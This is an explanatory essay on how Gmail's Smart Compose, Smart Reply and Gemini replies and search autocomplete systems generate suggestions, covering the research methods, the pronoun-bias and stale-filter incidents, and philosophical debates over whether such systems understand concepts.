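In one test account, the user had typed "Will this work for sm". The global network alone suggested "small group?", and the personal model alone suggested "smartcompose," the project's name. Suppose the personal model gives "smartcompose" 0.7 and "small" 0.05, while the global network gives them 0 and 0.4. The personal model's weight, α, worked best at 0.4 in the engineers' offline tests. With that weight, "smartcompose" scores 0.28 and "small" scores 0.26, so "smartcompose" ranks first.

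The mixture suggested "smartcompose?". The personal model had ended the sentence with a full stop, probably because an n-gram model uses only the last few words and "Will" was too far back. So the name came from the personal model's table of counts, and the question mark came from the LSTM. Users accepted suggestions about 6% more often after Google introduced the personal models.

### "Him" and "her"

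In January 2018, a research scientist at Google typed "I am meeting an investor next week" and Smart Compose suggested a follow-up question about meeting "him". Paul Lambert, Gmail's product manager, described the incident to Reuters, according to Global News' *Google blocks gendered pronouns like ‘her’ or ‘him’ from its new AI*. Chen and colleagues report that replacing "investor" with "nurse" produced "her". The team tried several workarounds and found none free of bias, so Google blocked every suggestion containing a gendered pronoun. Google said the block was already in place when Smart Compose launched in May, according to Mashable's *Google got rid of Smart Compose pronouns because humans are sexist*. The block became public that November.

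The network had done what it was trained to do. If "him" follows a mention of an investor in 80% of emails and "her" in 20%, an ideal language model gives "him" a probability of 0.8. That is correct for the emails as a whole, but the user is meeting one particular investor, and the sentence doesn't indicate that person's gender. The confidence threshold doesn't prevent this error, because the imbalance in the emails gives "him" a high score. Lowering the model's perplexity wouldn't help either, because a model that reproduces the statistics of the emails more accurately also reproduces their imbalance more accurately.

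More context might have helped, since earlier emails often name the person. But Google's software replaced personal names with a placeholder before the network received the text, so the network couldn't use first names even as an imperfect clue.

Critics can cite this case as one where the system used word statistics in place of a fact about a person. It does not by itself show that the network failed to understand "investor", because someone who knows what an investor is might make the same guess. But a careful writer can notice that the information is missing and choose "them", or ask. In Smart Compose, the engineers made that judgment, and they also decided that this mistake mattered more than others. Lambert called gender "a big, big thing" to get wrong.

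The block was crude, since it also removed pronouns that the conversation had made certain. But it affected fewer than 1% of the suggestions Smart Compose would have made, and Google also applied it to Smart Reply's approved list. Gmail still offers Smart Compose in 2026. Google's *Use Smart Compose in Gmail* describes the technology as "language understanding models" that learn "about the world" from common phrases and can pick up human biases with them. That description is loose, since in the investor example the network learned only how people write about investors.

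### Replies written by Gemini

Google first used Gemini for suggested replies in September 2024. *Gemini in Gmail will now provide contextual Smart Replies* (Google, 2024) explains that users sometimes want to say more than "Sounds good to me!" Contextual Smart Replies take the whole email thread into account and offer several longer answers, which users can preview, edit and send. At first only customers who paid extra for Gemini had them, but in March 2025 Google included them in its ordinary business plans (Google, 2025).

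These replies still drew on a single conversation. In May 2025, Google's chief executive announced a version that would also search the user's old emails and Google Drive files (Pichai, 2025, *Google I/O 2025*). If a friend asked for advice about a road trip the user had once taken, Gemini would find the itinerary and draft an answer with the relevant details. It would also copy the user's usual greeting and favourite words.

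Suggested Replies followed in January 2026, first in the United States and in English. Gmail drafts an answer, which the user can change before sending. In Google's example, an aunt asks whether she should bring cake instead of pie to a family gathering. Google announced that the feature would match how people write and be free for everyone, but according to its help page, only people with a paid plan get personalised replies. Those replies can include details from other emails, such as flight times and hotel booking codes.

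Help Me Write starts from an instruction instead of an incoming message. *More personalized and proactive assistance in Gmail coming to business customers* (Barnes, 2026) uses the prompt "Write a quick status email to Aisha" about a named project, for which Gemini collects dates and budgets from emails, chats and files. Google's *Improvements To Help Me Write in Gmail* (2026) announced this kind of personalisation for paying customers in May. In July, Google (2026) let users revise a draft by typing further instructions, such as to add a deadline. In November, Google began giving all adult Workspace users a version that writes drafts without personalisation.

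Google is also moving toward systems that act on email with less prompting. In May 2026, it added draft replies to AI Inbox, a Gmail view that lists what the user needs to do. It also announced Gemini Spark, an agent that can carry out tasks across a user's apps and is designed to ask before it sends an email. In *Google could soon let Gemini handle your Gmail inbox for you*, Gangwar (2026) reports finding labels such as "Start with Gemini" and "Ready for review" in the Gmail app's code. These labels suggest that users will be able to hand a task from AI Inbox to Gemini and approve the result, although Google had not released such a feature when Gangwar wrote in October.

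### What Google has and has not disclosed

Google's engineers published Smart Compose's inputs, search method and test results. In its announcements and help pages, Google describes the Gemini features mostly by what they do. It credits "many" of the January improvements to Gemini 3 but does not say there which model writes Suggested Replies or how large it is. Users can open a list of the emails and files used for a personalised draft, but Google does not explain on these pages how Gemini selects them, how it imitates a person's style, or how often its drafts contain mistakes. It also says a suggested reply "may not always be available", without explaining whether something like the old confidence threshold decides this.

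Google trained Smart Compose on users' emails, and its engineers tested the model to check that it had memorised only common phrases used by several people. According to Google's *Here’s how we built Gmail to keep your data secure and private* (2026), the company does not train Gemini on personal emails, and Gemini does not retain them after completing a request. Gemini thus uses a person's emails as input for one task, without any change to its parameters. For example, it can include a flight time from the user's inbox in a draft even though that time was not in its training data.

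### From approved sentences to a person's files

If a friend asked, "What time do you land on Friday?", Smart Reply could offer only a sentence from its response set, perhaps "I'll let you know." Smart Compose could complete a phrase the user had begun, but it had access to the landing time only if the time appeared in the conversation. A personalised Suggested Reply can find the airline's confirmation and propose "I land at 6:40 pm."

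A useful reply is now better evidence of understanding than it was in 2015. A list of the most frequent replies did surprisingly well in Smart Reply's ranking test, but no such list contains the landing time of one person's flight. Unless it guesses correctly, the system has to connect the question with the right line of the right email. A critic can still describe this as search followed by copying, and a single correct answer would not settle whether the system understands. Varied questions would be a harder test, such as asking for the landing time when the user has rebooked the flight and the inbox holds two confirmations.

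Open-ended text also allows mistakes that the response set ruled out. "Sure, I'll be there." might commit someone to a meeting they wanted to avoid, but it contains no time or booking code to get wrong. Gemini could take the landing time from the cancelled booking, and the reply would read just as fluently. People at Google could inspect a fixed list of sentences before users saw them, but they cannot inspect each reply that Gemini composes from one person's inbox, so the user has to check the landing time before sending the reply.

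## How a search engine completes a query

Smart Reply's response set left out replies that were too long or too specific. A search engine that suggests only past searches similarly leaves out queries nobody has entered before. According to Google's *Understanding searches better than ever before* (2019), 15% of the queries the company receives are ones it has never seen. Engineers have tried several ways to suggest new queries, from joining pieces of old ones to having a language model write them. The detailed accounts come mostly from university researchers and companies such as Microsoft, LinkedIn and Apple, because Google describes its own autocomplete only in outline.

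### Counting past queries

The basic method is most popular completion, which suggests the most frequent past queries that begin with the prefix, or what the user has typed so far. Bar-Yossef and Kraus (2011) justify this method in *Context-Sensitive Query Auto-Completion*. If P(q) is the probability that the next query will be q, the best suggestion for a prefix is the query with the highest P(q) among those that begin with it. The search engine doesn't know P(q), so it estimates it from each query's share of past searches.

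Here is an invented log of 1,290 searches.

| Query | Times searched |
|---|---|
| cheap flights | 500 |
| cheapest gas near me | 300 |
| cheapest flights | 200 |
| taxi to airport | 90 |
| cheapest flights to hawaii | 80 |
| flights from boston to miami | 60 |
| flights from seattle to vancouver | 40 |
| cheapest flights from seattle | 20 |

Suppose a user wants to search for "cheapest flights from seattle to vancouver". After the letter "c", the top suggestion is "cheap flights", which accounts for 500 of the 1,100 searches that begin with "c". After "cheapest f", only 300 searches match, and "cheapest flights" accounts for two thirds of them. After "cheapest flights from", the only match is "cheapest flights from seattle". Once the user has typed "cheapest flights from seattle to", the suggestions disappear because no query in the log begins that way. The log contains "flights from seattle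 to vancouver" 40 times, but most popular completion can't suggest it because it begins with "flights" rather than "cheapest".

The method is also weak at the start of a query, when thousands of completions are possible. Bar-Yossef and Kraus tested it on a public log of AOL searches from 2006. After one character, its mean reciprocal rank, the measure used above for Smart Reply, was only 0.187. They improved this by using the person's recent searches. Someone who has just looked up Richard Nixon and types "am" probably wants "american presidents", not "amazon".

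Bar-Yossef and Kraus represented each query by a long list of weighted words from related queries, and favoured completions whose lists resembled those of the user's recent searches. They could not simply count which queries tend to follow which, because they estimated that 89% of pairs of consecutive queries are new. When the recent searches were relevant, their method scored 48% higher than ranking by popularity after the user had typed one character. When the searches were irrelevant, it scored almost nothing, so they combined similarity with popularity, which scored 31.5% higher on average than popularity alone. The method still chose among stored queries, so it could not complete a phrase that none of them began with, such as "cheapest flights from seattle to".

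### Borrowing the ending of another query

*Query Auto-Completion for Rare Prefixes* (Mitra and Craswell, 2015) proposed attaching common endings to whatever the user has typed. The program collected the 100,000 most frequent endings in past queries and looked up those that start with the last word of the prefix. In the invented log, the endings that start with "to" are "to airport" (90 searches), "to hawaii" (80), "to miami" (60) and "to vancouver" (40). The program can therefore suggest "cheapest flights from seattle to vancouver", which nobody in the log has typed. But ranking by frequency alone would put "cheapest flights from seattle to airport" first.

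Mitra and Craswell, who worked at Microsoft, trained a model to rank suggestions using several clues, including how often the word sequences in a suggestion appear in past queries. Another clue came from a neural network that turned the typed prefix and the suggested ending into two lists of 128 numbers and compared them, much as the later Smart Reply did with emails and replies. The network was trained on real queries cut in two, so "breaking bad cast" supplied both "breaking" with "bad cast" and "breaking bad" with "cast".

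When this network alone ranked the endings for "cheapest flights from seattle to", the top six were all sensible destinations: "dc", "washington dc", "bermuda", "bahamas", "aruba" and "punta cana". "Airport" came seventh, ahead of "miami". Mitra and Craswell comment that one can take a flight to an airport, but that the suggestion is meaningless here. It probably ranked highly because airports and flights appear in the same queries. The network had learned to associate the two, but not that this query should end with the name of a place.

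Word counts improved the ranking more than the network did. On the AOL log, a ranking model with neither had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.2105. Adding the network alone raised it to 0.2248, adding the counts alone raised it to 0.2441, and adding both raised it to 0.2453. All test prefixes contained at least one complete word. The next table breaks down the full model's result.

| Type of prefix | Share of test | Most popular completion | With borrowed endings |
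|---|---|---|---|
| Among the 100,000 most common | 27% | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Rarer | 24% | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Never seen | 49% | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| All | 100% | 0.14 | 0.25 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the half of the test whose prefixes were not in the log. Mitra and Craswell did not measure how often their program produced nonsense like the airport query.

### Generating a query letter by letter

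*Personalized Language Model for Query Auto-Completion* (Jaech and Ostendorf, 2018) describes how Park and Chiba, in 2017, generated completions with an LSTM that predicts text one character at a time, instead of assembling them from stored pieces. Given "cheapest flights from seattle to ", such a network assigns a probability to every possible next character. Suppose it gives "v" a probability of 0.08, then "a" 0.6, then "n" 0.7, and the remaining letters of "vancouver" a combined probability of 0.9. Multiplying these gives the completion a probability of about 0.03. A beam search compares it with the alternatives without trying every possible string.

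In *Personalized neural language models for real-world query auto completion*, Fiorini and Lu (2018) explain that letters carry little information about meaning, so whenever Park and Chiba's network reached a space, it also received an embedding of the word just finished. They point out one weakness, which is that short completions have an advantage because each extra letter multiplies the probability by a number below one. For the prefix "www", the system suggested "www my" and "www yahoo" alongside full addresses.

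Fiorini and Lu rebuilt the system and compared it with most popular completion on the AOL log. The version they tested ranked the network's suggestions together with the most popular ones. The final row shows their own system, which uses popularity for anything in the log and a network for everything else. These scores can't be compared with Mitra and Craswell's because the test prefixes differ.

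| Method | Seen before | Never seen | All | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular completion | 0.461 | 0.000 | 0.184 | 0.24 s |
| Park and Chiba's system | 0.430 | 0.306 | 0.356 | 1.33 s |
| Popularity or network, as needed | 0.461 | 0.326 | 0.380 | 0.68 s |

A table of counts beat the neural system on queries that had been seen before. The results for unseen queries matter more to the argument about understanding, because the neural system's score of 0.306 there cannot come from looking up what other people typed after the same prefix.

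As in the Smart Reply test, only an exact match counts as correct. Fiorini and Lu, of the US National Library of Medicine, found that people searching its database of medical papers followed "breast cancer" with 1,169 different endings in a single day. For these searches, their networks suggested sensible queries but seldom the exact one. No system they tested scored above 0.187 overall.

Jaech and Ostendorf adapted the letter-by-letter approach to individual users. They gave each person an embedding that changes with every query, while the rest of the network stays fixed. When a new user typed "ba", the network suggested "bank of america", "barnes and noble" and "babiesrus". After five searches such as "espn" and "yankees", "basketball" and "baseball" moved up to second and third place.

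Jaech and Ostendorf compared two ways of connecting the user's embedding to the network. In one, the embedding added a fixed amount to the network's internal sums, and in the other, it changed the weights in those sums. The larger versions of the two designs had almost the same mean reciprocal rank, 0.308 and 0.309. Jaech and Ostendorf then entered "high school softball" and "math homework help" and checked which common queries had become more likely. In the design that changed the weights, these included "high school musical", the singer "chris brown" and "funnyjunk.com", all things a teenager might look up. In the simpler design, they included "homes for sale" and "modular homes", apparently because "homework" contains "home".

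This check covered only a few example searches, but it bears on Henderson and colleagues' proposal that useful responses are evidence of understanding. One network seems to have learned something about the person and the other something about spelling, yet the usual test of usefulness hardly distinguished them.

### Ranking in three milliseconds

A system that needs 1.33 seconds is too slow to respond to every keystroke. Wang, Guo and colleagues solved this problem for LinkedIn's job search in *Efficient Neural Query Auto Completion* (2020) by going back to stored endings and using a neural network only to rank them.

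Wang and colleagues first improved the choice of endings. Mitra and Craswell had matched only the last word of the prefix. Wang and colleagues' program drops one word at a time from the front, so it looks for endings that start with "flights from seattle to", then "from seattle to", then "seattle to", and finally "to". In the invented log, the longest of these matches "flights from seattle to vancouver", which moves "vancouver" from fourth place to first. On the AOL log, their program suggested "sfo" and "vancouver" ahead of "airport" and "study". The wanted query was among the ten candidates for 31.5% of unseen prefixes, up from 29.7%.

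The slow part of ranking is turning scores into probabilities. In the notation used above for neural language models, where y is the network's score for a word,

log P(word | earlier words) = y − log(sum of e^y over the vocabulary)

With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, the network has to compute 30,000 scores to get the probability of one. Wang and colleagues replaced the entire second term with a single number b, which the network learns in training:

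score of a query = sum over its words of (y − b)

The results are no longer probabilities, but they can still be used to rank candidates. After "cheapest flights from seattle to", the omitted sum is the same for "vancouver" as for "airport" because it depends only on the words before them, so leaving it out doesn't change which of the two fits better as the next word. The sum differs between candidates whose earlier words differ, so the shortcut is an approximation. The constant b also penalises each additional word, which suits search because people type short queries more often.

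Ranking ten candidates now took about 3 milliseconds instead of about 55, and the mean reciprocal rank fell only from 0.3331 to 0.3328. As in Fiorini and Lu's test, ranking by frequency worked better for prefixes in the log, so Wang and colleagues kept it for those. They tried the system for two weeks on half of LinkedIn's job searches and compared it with a ranking model that used hand-designed features. Clicks on the top five suggestions rose by 0.68%, and clicks to apply for a job rose by 1.45%.

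### Language models that write the suggestions

Microsoft added generated completions to its search engine Bing in 2020. According to Microsoft's *Introducing the next wave of AI at Scale innovations in Bing*, Bing still used past queries to suggest completions for the most common prefixes. For long queries, Bing could previously finish only the word the user was typing. It now used a version of Microsoft's Turing-NLG language model to suggest whole phrases for prefixes such as "best way to repair burnt".

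*Unifying Ranking and Generation in Query Auto-Completion* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, February 2026) describes a system from Apple in which a large language model writes the entire list of suggestions at once. The system was built for a mobile app search engine. It first retrieves past queries that match the prefix and apps that might satisfy the user, then adds them to the model's input with descriptions, ratings and figures on how often people chose them. The model can then suggest existing space exploration apps for "apps take me to the moo", when it might otherwise invent an app that flies people to the moon.

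Yuan and colleagues trained the model in two stages. They began with about 50,000 examples of good lists. A larger language model wrote most of these, after a process in which one model criticised draft lists and another revised them. The trained model then wrote several lists for each prefix, and automatic checkers scored every list on six objectives:

- relevance to the prefix
- safety
- engagement, estimated from how often similar suggestions led to clicks or downloads
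- whether each suggestion finds anything in the catalogue
- whether each suggestion follows from the retrieved material
- diversity

The total reward for a list was a weighted sum of the six scores, or zero if the list had the wrong format. From lists with clearly different rewards, the researchers formed pairs of a better and a worse list and minimised

loss = −log σ( β log [P(better) / P₀(better)] − β log [P(worse) / P₀(worse)] )

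P is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a list, P₀ is the probability the model assigned to it before this stage, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the better list gains probability relative to the worse one. The comparison with P₀ discourages the model from drifting far from what it learned in the first stage.

A travel site could use the same design to complete the query "cheapest flights from seattle to". It would retrieve the routes it sells, and a suggestion like "cheapest flights from seattle to atlantis" would lose reward because a search for it would find no flights.

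The table compares Apple's larger model with a conventional system that ranks past queries.

| Measure | Ranked past queries | Model after first stage | Fully trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefixes with at least one suggestion | 84.6% | 93.8% | 93.0% |
| Relevance score | 0.646 | 0.685 | 0.687 |
| Lists with an unsafe suggestion | 0.37% | 1.01% | 0.65% |
| Lists with a suggestion that finds nothing | 0.28% | 3.96% | 0.49% |

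The language model covered more prefixes than the old system and its suggestions were more relevant, but it also produced more unsafe and empty ones. Training on the six objectives removed most of the empty suggestions. Even with retrieval, 9.4% of the model's lists contained at least one suggestion that, according to a checker, did not follow from the retrieved material. For a smaller model, the figure was 15.9%.

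In use, the larger model writes lists of suggestions for common prefixes in advance, and the smaller one handles the rest in about a tenth of a second. Yuan and colleagues tested this arrangement on 10% of live traffic. Users typed 5.44% fewer characters and took suggestions 3.46% more often. Human raters preferred the new lists to the old ones, but they slightly preferred those from a version trained without the engagement objective, which had made users more likely to act on suggestions.

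### What Google discloses about autocomplete

According to Google's help page, autocomplete predictions are based on common past searches that match the prefix, as well as the query's language and location, rising interest in a topic and the user's own past searches. Google explained in a 2020 post that "driving test", for example, brings up different places in California and Ontario, with the Canadian spelling "centre" in Ontario. In an older explainer, Google estimates that autocomplete reduces typing by about 25% on average.

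Google also predicts single words and phrases, using past searches and "word patterns found across the web". In the 2020 post's example, few people search for "the name of the thing at the front" of some object, but many search for "the front of a ship" or "the front of a car", so autocomplete can suggest the end of the query without a record of the whole query. This resembles the method of borrowed endings, which would let Google complete "cheapest flights from seattle to" from other people's flight searches. Google does not say whether autocomplete works that way internally.

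None of these accounts names a model or makes clear whether Google generates and ranks its predictions with a table of counts, a neural network or both. Google's *How Machine Learning improved the Chrome address bar*, from April 2024, comes closest. It describes how Google had begun to use machine learning to choose which web pages Chrome's address bar suggests, and planned to use the same models later to score search suggestions. That plan is for the browser and doesn't establish what runs behind the search box on Google's homepage.

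Google has published more detail about its policies for predictions. Automated systems try to block predictions that are violent, sexually explicit, hateful, disparaging or dangerous, and staff remove those that get through. Google also forbids predictions that take a position for or against a politician, make possibly dangerous health claims, or accuse a named person of a serious crime without good evidence. The filters affect only the predictions, so users can still type any query in full and get results.

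### A filter that outlived its assumption

On 13 July 2024, a gunman shot at Donald Trump, then a former president, at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. When people began to type a search about the assassination attempt, autocomplete gave no suggestions. Senator Roger Marshall wrote to Google about it, and Isakowitz (2024), the company's vice president for government affairs in the US and Canada, replied on 12 August.

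According to the letter, Google's systems blocked predictions about hypothetical violence against current political figures, though not against historical ones such as President Truman. The filter applied to a whole category of searches. Before 13 July, any prediction about an assassination attempt on Trump would have been inappropriate, but after the shooting the filter kept blocking predictions about what was now a real event. Isakowitz blamed "out-of-date systems" and wrote that Google had begun to roll out improvements to them.

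Other people had complained that autocomplete showed no relevant predictions for "President Donald". Isakowitz attributed that to a separate bug, which also affected searches for Barack Obama and other former presidents of both parties. All of this is Google's own account, which it wrote in response to a political complaint.

If the account is right, the part of autocomplete that counts searches was probably not at fault, since interest in the shooting was enormous and autocomplete normally favours topics with rising interest. The filter failed because its rule depended on a fact about the world that had changed, while the wording of the queries stayed the same. The case is better evidence of missing information than of a failure to understand language, because a clerk who understood every word but followed last month's instructions would have blocked the same predictions. Critics can still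 fairly say that the system handles sentences about an assassination attempt with no grasp of whether one has taken place.

### BERT and the finished query

Google has disclosed much more about how it interprets a query after the user has entered it. In 2019, it began to use BERT, a transformer that relates each word in a query to all the words before and after it. Google used BERT to rank search results and to choose the short answers that appear above some of them, not to complete queries. Google's *How AI powers great search results* lists BERT, RankBrain and neural matching among the systems that improve the ranking.

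Google's main example was the query "2019 brazil traveler to usa need a visa". Earlier versions of Search returned pages for US citizens travelling to Brazil. Those pages also contain the words "brazil", "usa", "traveler" and "visa", and only the position of "to" shows who is going where. With BERT, Search returned a page for Brazilians travelling to the US. The same problem arises with "cheapest flights from seattle to vancouver" and "cheapest flights from vancouver to seattle", which contain the same words.

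Google expected BERT to help with one in ten English-language searches in the US. Google chose the examples itself and did not report how often results got better or worse. In the one failure it included, the query was "what state is south of Nebraska", and BERT's best guess was a community called South Nebraska, although the answer is Kansas. The visa example shows that BERT can use a small word to work out a relation between two countries, but in the Nebraska example it favored a name that resembled the question and missed the relation.

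### The 2026 search box

The search box that Google unveiled in May 2026 accepts text, images, files, videos and browser tabs. Google intended its "AI-powered suggestions that go beyond autocomplete" to help users formulate a question. They appear as the user types, according to Axios' *Google unveils broad new push to put AI everywhere* (2026). In the same announcement, Google made Gemini 3.5 Flash the default model for AI Mode, the part of Search where people converse with a language model. Google did not say whether that model also generates the suggestions in the search box, or how the suggestions are chosen.

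In an older explainer, Google insisted on the word "predictions" because autocomplete was meant to help people finish a search they already intended, not to propose new kinds of search. The new search box does propose them, which makes the usual test of autocomplete, mean reciprocal rank, hard to apply. It compares each suggestion with the query the user went on to enter. Suppose someone types "cheapest flights from seattle to", meaning to add "vancouver", and the box offers "cheapest flights from seattle to somewhere warm in January". The suggestion counts as a miss if the user ignores it and a hit if the user takes it, but the score doesn't measure whether it was the better question.

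## What it takes to understand a concept

People at Google have used the word "understanding" for different achievements. Henderson and colleagues treated useful replies as evidence of it, while Strope and Kurzweil asked whether their network's vectors captured what emails mean. In January 2026, Gmail's head of product, Blake Barnes, told reporters that the AI understands a user's writing style "and also what's going on in your life" (Munis 2026, *Google takes first steps toward an AI product*). A program could imitate someone's sign-offs by counting them, but following events in a person's life seems to take some grasp of what the emails are about. Philosophers disagree about what such a grasp requires, and whether a given system has it depends on whose account one adopts.

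### Usefulness as evidence

Henderson and colleagues had a practical reason for looking at usefulness. Older language programs used hand-written rules to translate each sentence into an explicit statement of its meaning, which an engineer could check. Smart Reply's network has only the vectors it learned in training, so there is no such statement to check. The engineers suggested judging a system of this kind more by how well it serves its users. Their idea amounts to this argument:

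1. A system that responds usefully to a wide range of messages is probably sensitive to what they mean.
2. Smart Reply responds usefully to a wide range of messages.
3. So Smart Reply is probably sensitive to what they mean.

Henderson and colleagues measured usefulness by the percentage of times that users clicked a suggestion when Smart Reply showed some. This gives a reason to doubt the first premise, because people also click on replies that would suit almost any message. The largest gain in clicks came from the bonus for common replies. Each reply's bonus is the same for every email, so it cannot have made the system more sensitive to any particular one.

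Bayes' rule gives the strength of the evidence from a single click:

odds of sensitivity after a click = odds before × P(click | sensitive) ÷ P(click | not sensitive)

Suppose users would click a suggested reply 30% of the time if the system were sensitive to meaning, and 20% of the time if it only offered generic replies. A click then multiplies the odds that the system is sensitive to meaning by 1.5, which is weak evidence. A correct answer to "What time do you land on Friday?" is much stronger evidence. If the chance of a correct answer were 30% if the system were sensitive to meaning and 0.1% if it were not, one correct answer would multiply those odds by 300.

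Usefulness is therefore good evidence of understanding only where a system without access to the meaning would rarely do as well. Most popular completion is useful to anyone who types "weath", yet it is only a table of counts. According to Munis, 70% of business users of Help Me Write took Gemini's suggestion, but this is hard to interpret without knowing how many would have accepted a standard template.

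Henderson and colleagues could answer that people who understand an email also tend to reply in ordinary words. Most people would write "Yes, I did." about the printed document, and the bonus moved the suggestions closer to that. This is a fair defence of the bonus, but it also means that the click rate reflects both sensitivity to the message and familiarity of wording, in unknown proportions.

### Meaning, syntax or association

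Strope and Kurzweil asked whether their vectors reflected a coarse "understanding" of what emails and replies mean or "more consistent syntactical patterns", meaning regularities in how people build sentences. Their evidence for understanding was that the system could find fitting replies that contained neither the email's keywords nor synonyms of them.

That rules out a program that looks for matching words, but not one that counts which words in emails go with which replies. "We had a baby girl last night" and "Congratulations!" have no words in common, but a table built from enough emails would still connect "baby" with "Congratulations!". This would be an association between topics, not a grasp of meaning or a syntactical pattern. A similar association probably made "airport" a high-ranking ending for "cheapest flights from seattle to".

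A better test would keep the topic the same but change the situation. "We got the house" calls for "Congratulations!", whereas "We thought we had got the house, but the seller backed out" does not. Strope and Kurzweil's announcement contains no such results, though they did discuss a message about an interesting person at a café who "gave me a glance". "Cool!" is a good reply if the glance was friendly and a bad one if it was hostile. They accepted that making such distinctions requires a lot of information about the world, and thought that a network could learn many of them from enough examples.

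### Understanding as an ability

Philosophers often write the names of concepts in capitals, so MEETING is the concept and "meeting" is the English word for it. On one account, to have the concept MEETING is to have certain abilities, such as telling meetings from other events and drawing conclusions about them. Scepticism about inner representations motivates this view, and Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Concepts*, trace that scepticism to Ludwig Wittgenstein.

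In sections 143 to 155 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein discusses people who learn to continue series of numbers. One person writes 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, and another watches and suddenly says that he can go on. The formula n² + n − 1 may have occurred to him, he may have noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, or he may have thought nothing in particular and simply continued. Wittgenstein argues that none of these events is the understanding itself, since the formula could also occur to someone who had no idea how to use it. The circumstances, such as what the person has learned before, justify saying that he understands.

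If Wittgenstein is right, no single inner event can settle whether a language model understands. A critic cannot dismiss the model because it has no flash of insight, and an engineer cannot equate understanding with the similarity between its vectors for "Are you free tomorrow?" and "Does tomorrow work for you?"

*Understanding Understanding* (2024) gives a similar account for AI, defining understanding as the ability to answer questions within a chosen scope and treating a good explanation as a substitute for many separate answers. If the scope is short replies to invitations, the 2017 Smart Reply does fairly well. If it also includes "How many people does it take to hold a meeting?", Smart Reply can still only choose from its approved sentences. Most popular completion can finish "zoom mee", but it would finish a nonsense word the same way if enough people had searched for it. A 2026 language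 model can define a meeting, identify two meetings that overlap and draft an apology for missing one.

Fodor's *Having Concepts* (2004) attacked the whole approach. If all dogs barked and nothing else did, someone who lacked the concept DOG but had the concept BARKER, for things that bark, could separate dogs from other animals perfectly. Asking about an imaginary silent dog would reveal the difference, but a similar question would not work for triangles. Every possible triangle is also a closed three-sided figure, so no sorting task, real or imagined, could establish whether someone sorts by angles or by sides. Fodor concludes that only sorting dogs as dogs would prove that someone has DOG, and doing that already requires the concept.

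### The parrot that says "that's red"

The philosopher Robert Brandom describes a parrot that has learned to say "that's red" whenever it sees something red. It may do this as reliably as any person, but it infers nothing from what it says. It does not treat "that's red" as a reason to call the thing coloured, or as a reason not to call it green. Brandom concludes that understanding a concept means knowing how it connects to other concepts through inference. PhilPapers' *inferential theories of concepts* distinguishes local theories, which hold that a few inferences determine a concept's identity, from holistic theories, which hold that many or all of them do.

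For MEETING, the inferences might include that a meeting involves at least two people and happens at some time, and that nobody has to attend if it is cancelled. The 2017 Smart Reply resembles the parrot. Because it scored each email on its own, it could suggest "Sure, I'll be there." in reply to an invitation to a noon meeting and again to a lunch at the same time. A 2026 language model that receives both emails can point out the clash and suggest moving the meeting or the lunch. Brandom might still object that a person who accepts an invitation takes on a commitment, while a model only produces the words.

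A model's answers may also contradict one another. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, asked Llama-3-8B, a small language model from Meta, about platypuses. It answered that platypuses are mammals, that they lay eggs, and that mammals do not lay eggs. Under one definition of knowledge the researchers considered, a belief must be consistent with everything else the believer accepts, so the model did not know that platypuses are mammals. It did know this under a more practical definition, which requires only that a belief lead to mostly correct predictions about relevant matters. A person could easily give the same three answers, since "mammals don't lay eggs" is a good rule of thumb.

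Defenders of the inferential account have trouble specifying which inferences matter. If all of them do, Fodor argues, hardly any two people share a concept. A manager who thinks meetings save time and an employee who thinks they waste it would have different concepts, and so could not disagree about meetings. If only some inferences matter, defenders need a principled way to pick them out, and Fodor argues that nobody has found one. The philosopher David Chalmers raises a further problem in *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*. One can often swap what a thinker's representations stand for without changing any inference between them, so the inferences alone may not determine what a thought is about.

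### Free recombination

Gareth Evans proposed a different requirement, which philosophers call the generality constraint, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G must also be able to think that a is G and that b is F. Suppose someone uses "The meeting is cancelled" and "Lunch is at noon" correctly but cannot understand "Lunch is cancelled." This person has probably learned the first sentence as a whole, without a separate concept of cancelling.

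Most popular completion treats each logged query as a single block. If its log contains "cancel zoom meeting" and "reschedule dentist appointment", it cannot suggest "reschedule zoom meeting" until someone has searched for it. The 2017 Smart Reply can compute a vector for an email that combines familiar n-grams in a new way, but it can only choose replies from its list.

Large language models recombine words fluently, but their training text is so vast that it is hard to know which combinations are new to them. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how researchers avoid this problem by training transformers on artificial datasets that leave out certain combinations. For example, a word might appear only as a subject in training and then as an object in the test. Standard transformers handled such cases almost perfectly but failed almost completely when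 the test required a new structure, such as phrases nested more deeply than any in training. Later research attributed much of this failure to quirks in how the datasets recorded meanings, and the transformers did significantly better without those quirks.

Researchers have also looked inside language models and found that, on some tasks, the models add a vector to each entity and a matching one to its attributes, which works like a shared label. This could let a model keep track of which meeting is at noon and which is at four. Whether this amounts to the kind of structured thought Evans had in mind is still debated.

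One difficulty for Evans is specifying how widely a thinker must be able to recombine concepts. Most people have the concepts MEETING and PRIME NUMBER, but few could say what it would be for a meeting to be a prime number. *The Generality of Particular Thought* argues against a strong version of the constraint and for a weaker one.

Fodor also used recombination to argue against the ability account. Blue things are easiest to recognise in daylight and night-flying things at night, so someone could be good at recognising both and still be very bad at recognising a night-flying bluebird. Fodor concluded that having a concept cannot consist in an ability to recognise its instances, because concepts combine freely and these abilities do not.

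### Thinking about meetings as such

According to Fodor, having the concept DOG just means being able to think about dogs as dogs. You could think about your grandmother's favourite animals, which happen to be dogs, without thinking of them as dogs. Fodor also held that a concept gets its content from its relation to the world rather than from its relations to other concepts, a view that Margolis and Laurence call conceptual atomism. Its great advantage is that people with very different beliefs can share a concept. A child who thinks whales are fish and a biologist who knows they are mammals can disagree about whales because both are thinking about whales.

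On this account, useful replies are at most a symptom of having a concept. Most popular completion stores the string of letters "meeting" and how often people typed it, which does not look like a thought about meetings. The 2017 Smart Reply has learned which replies go with the word, which is hardly more like such a thought. A 2026 language model is a less clear case. It learned from text written by millions of people who had attended meetings, so whether it has the concept depends on whether that indirect connection is enough for its words to refer to meetings.

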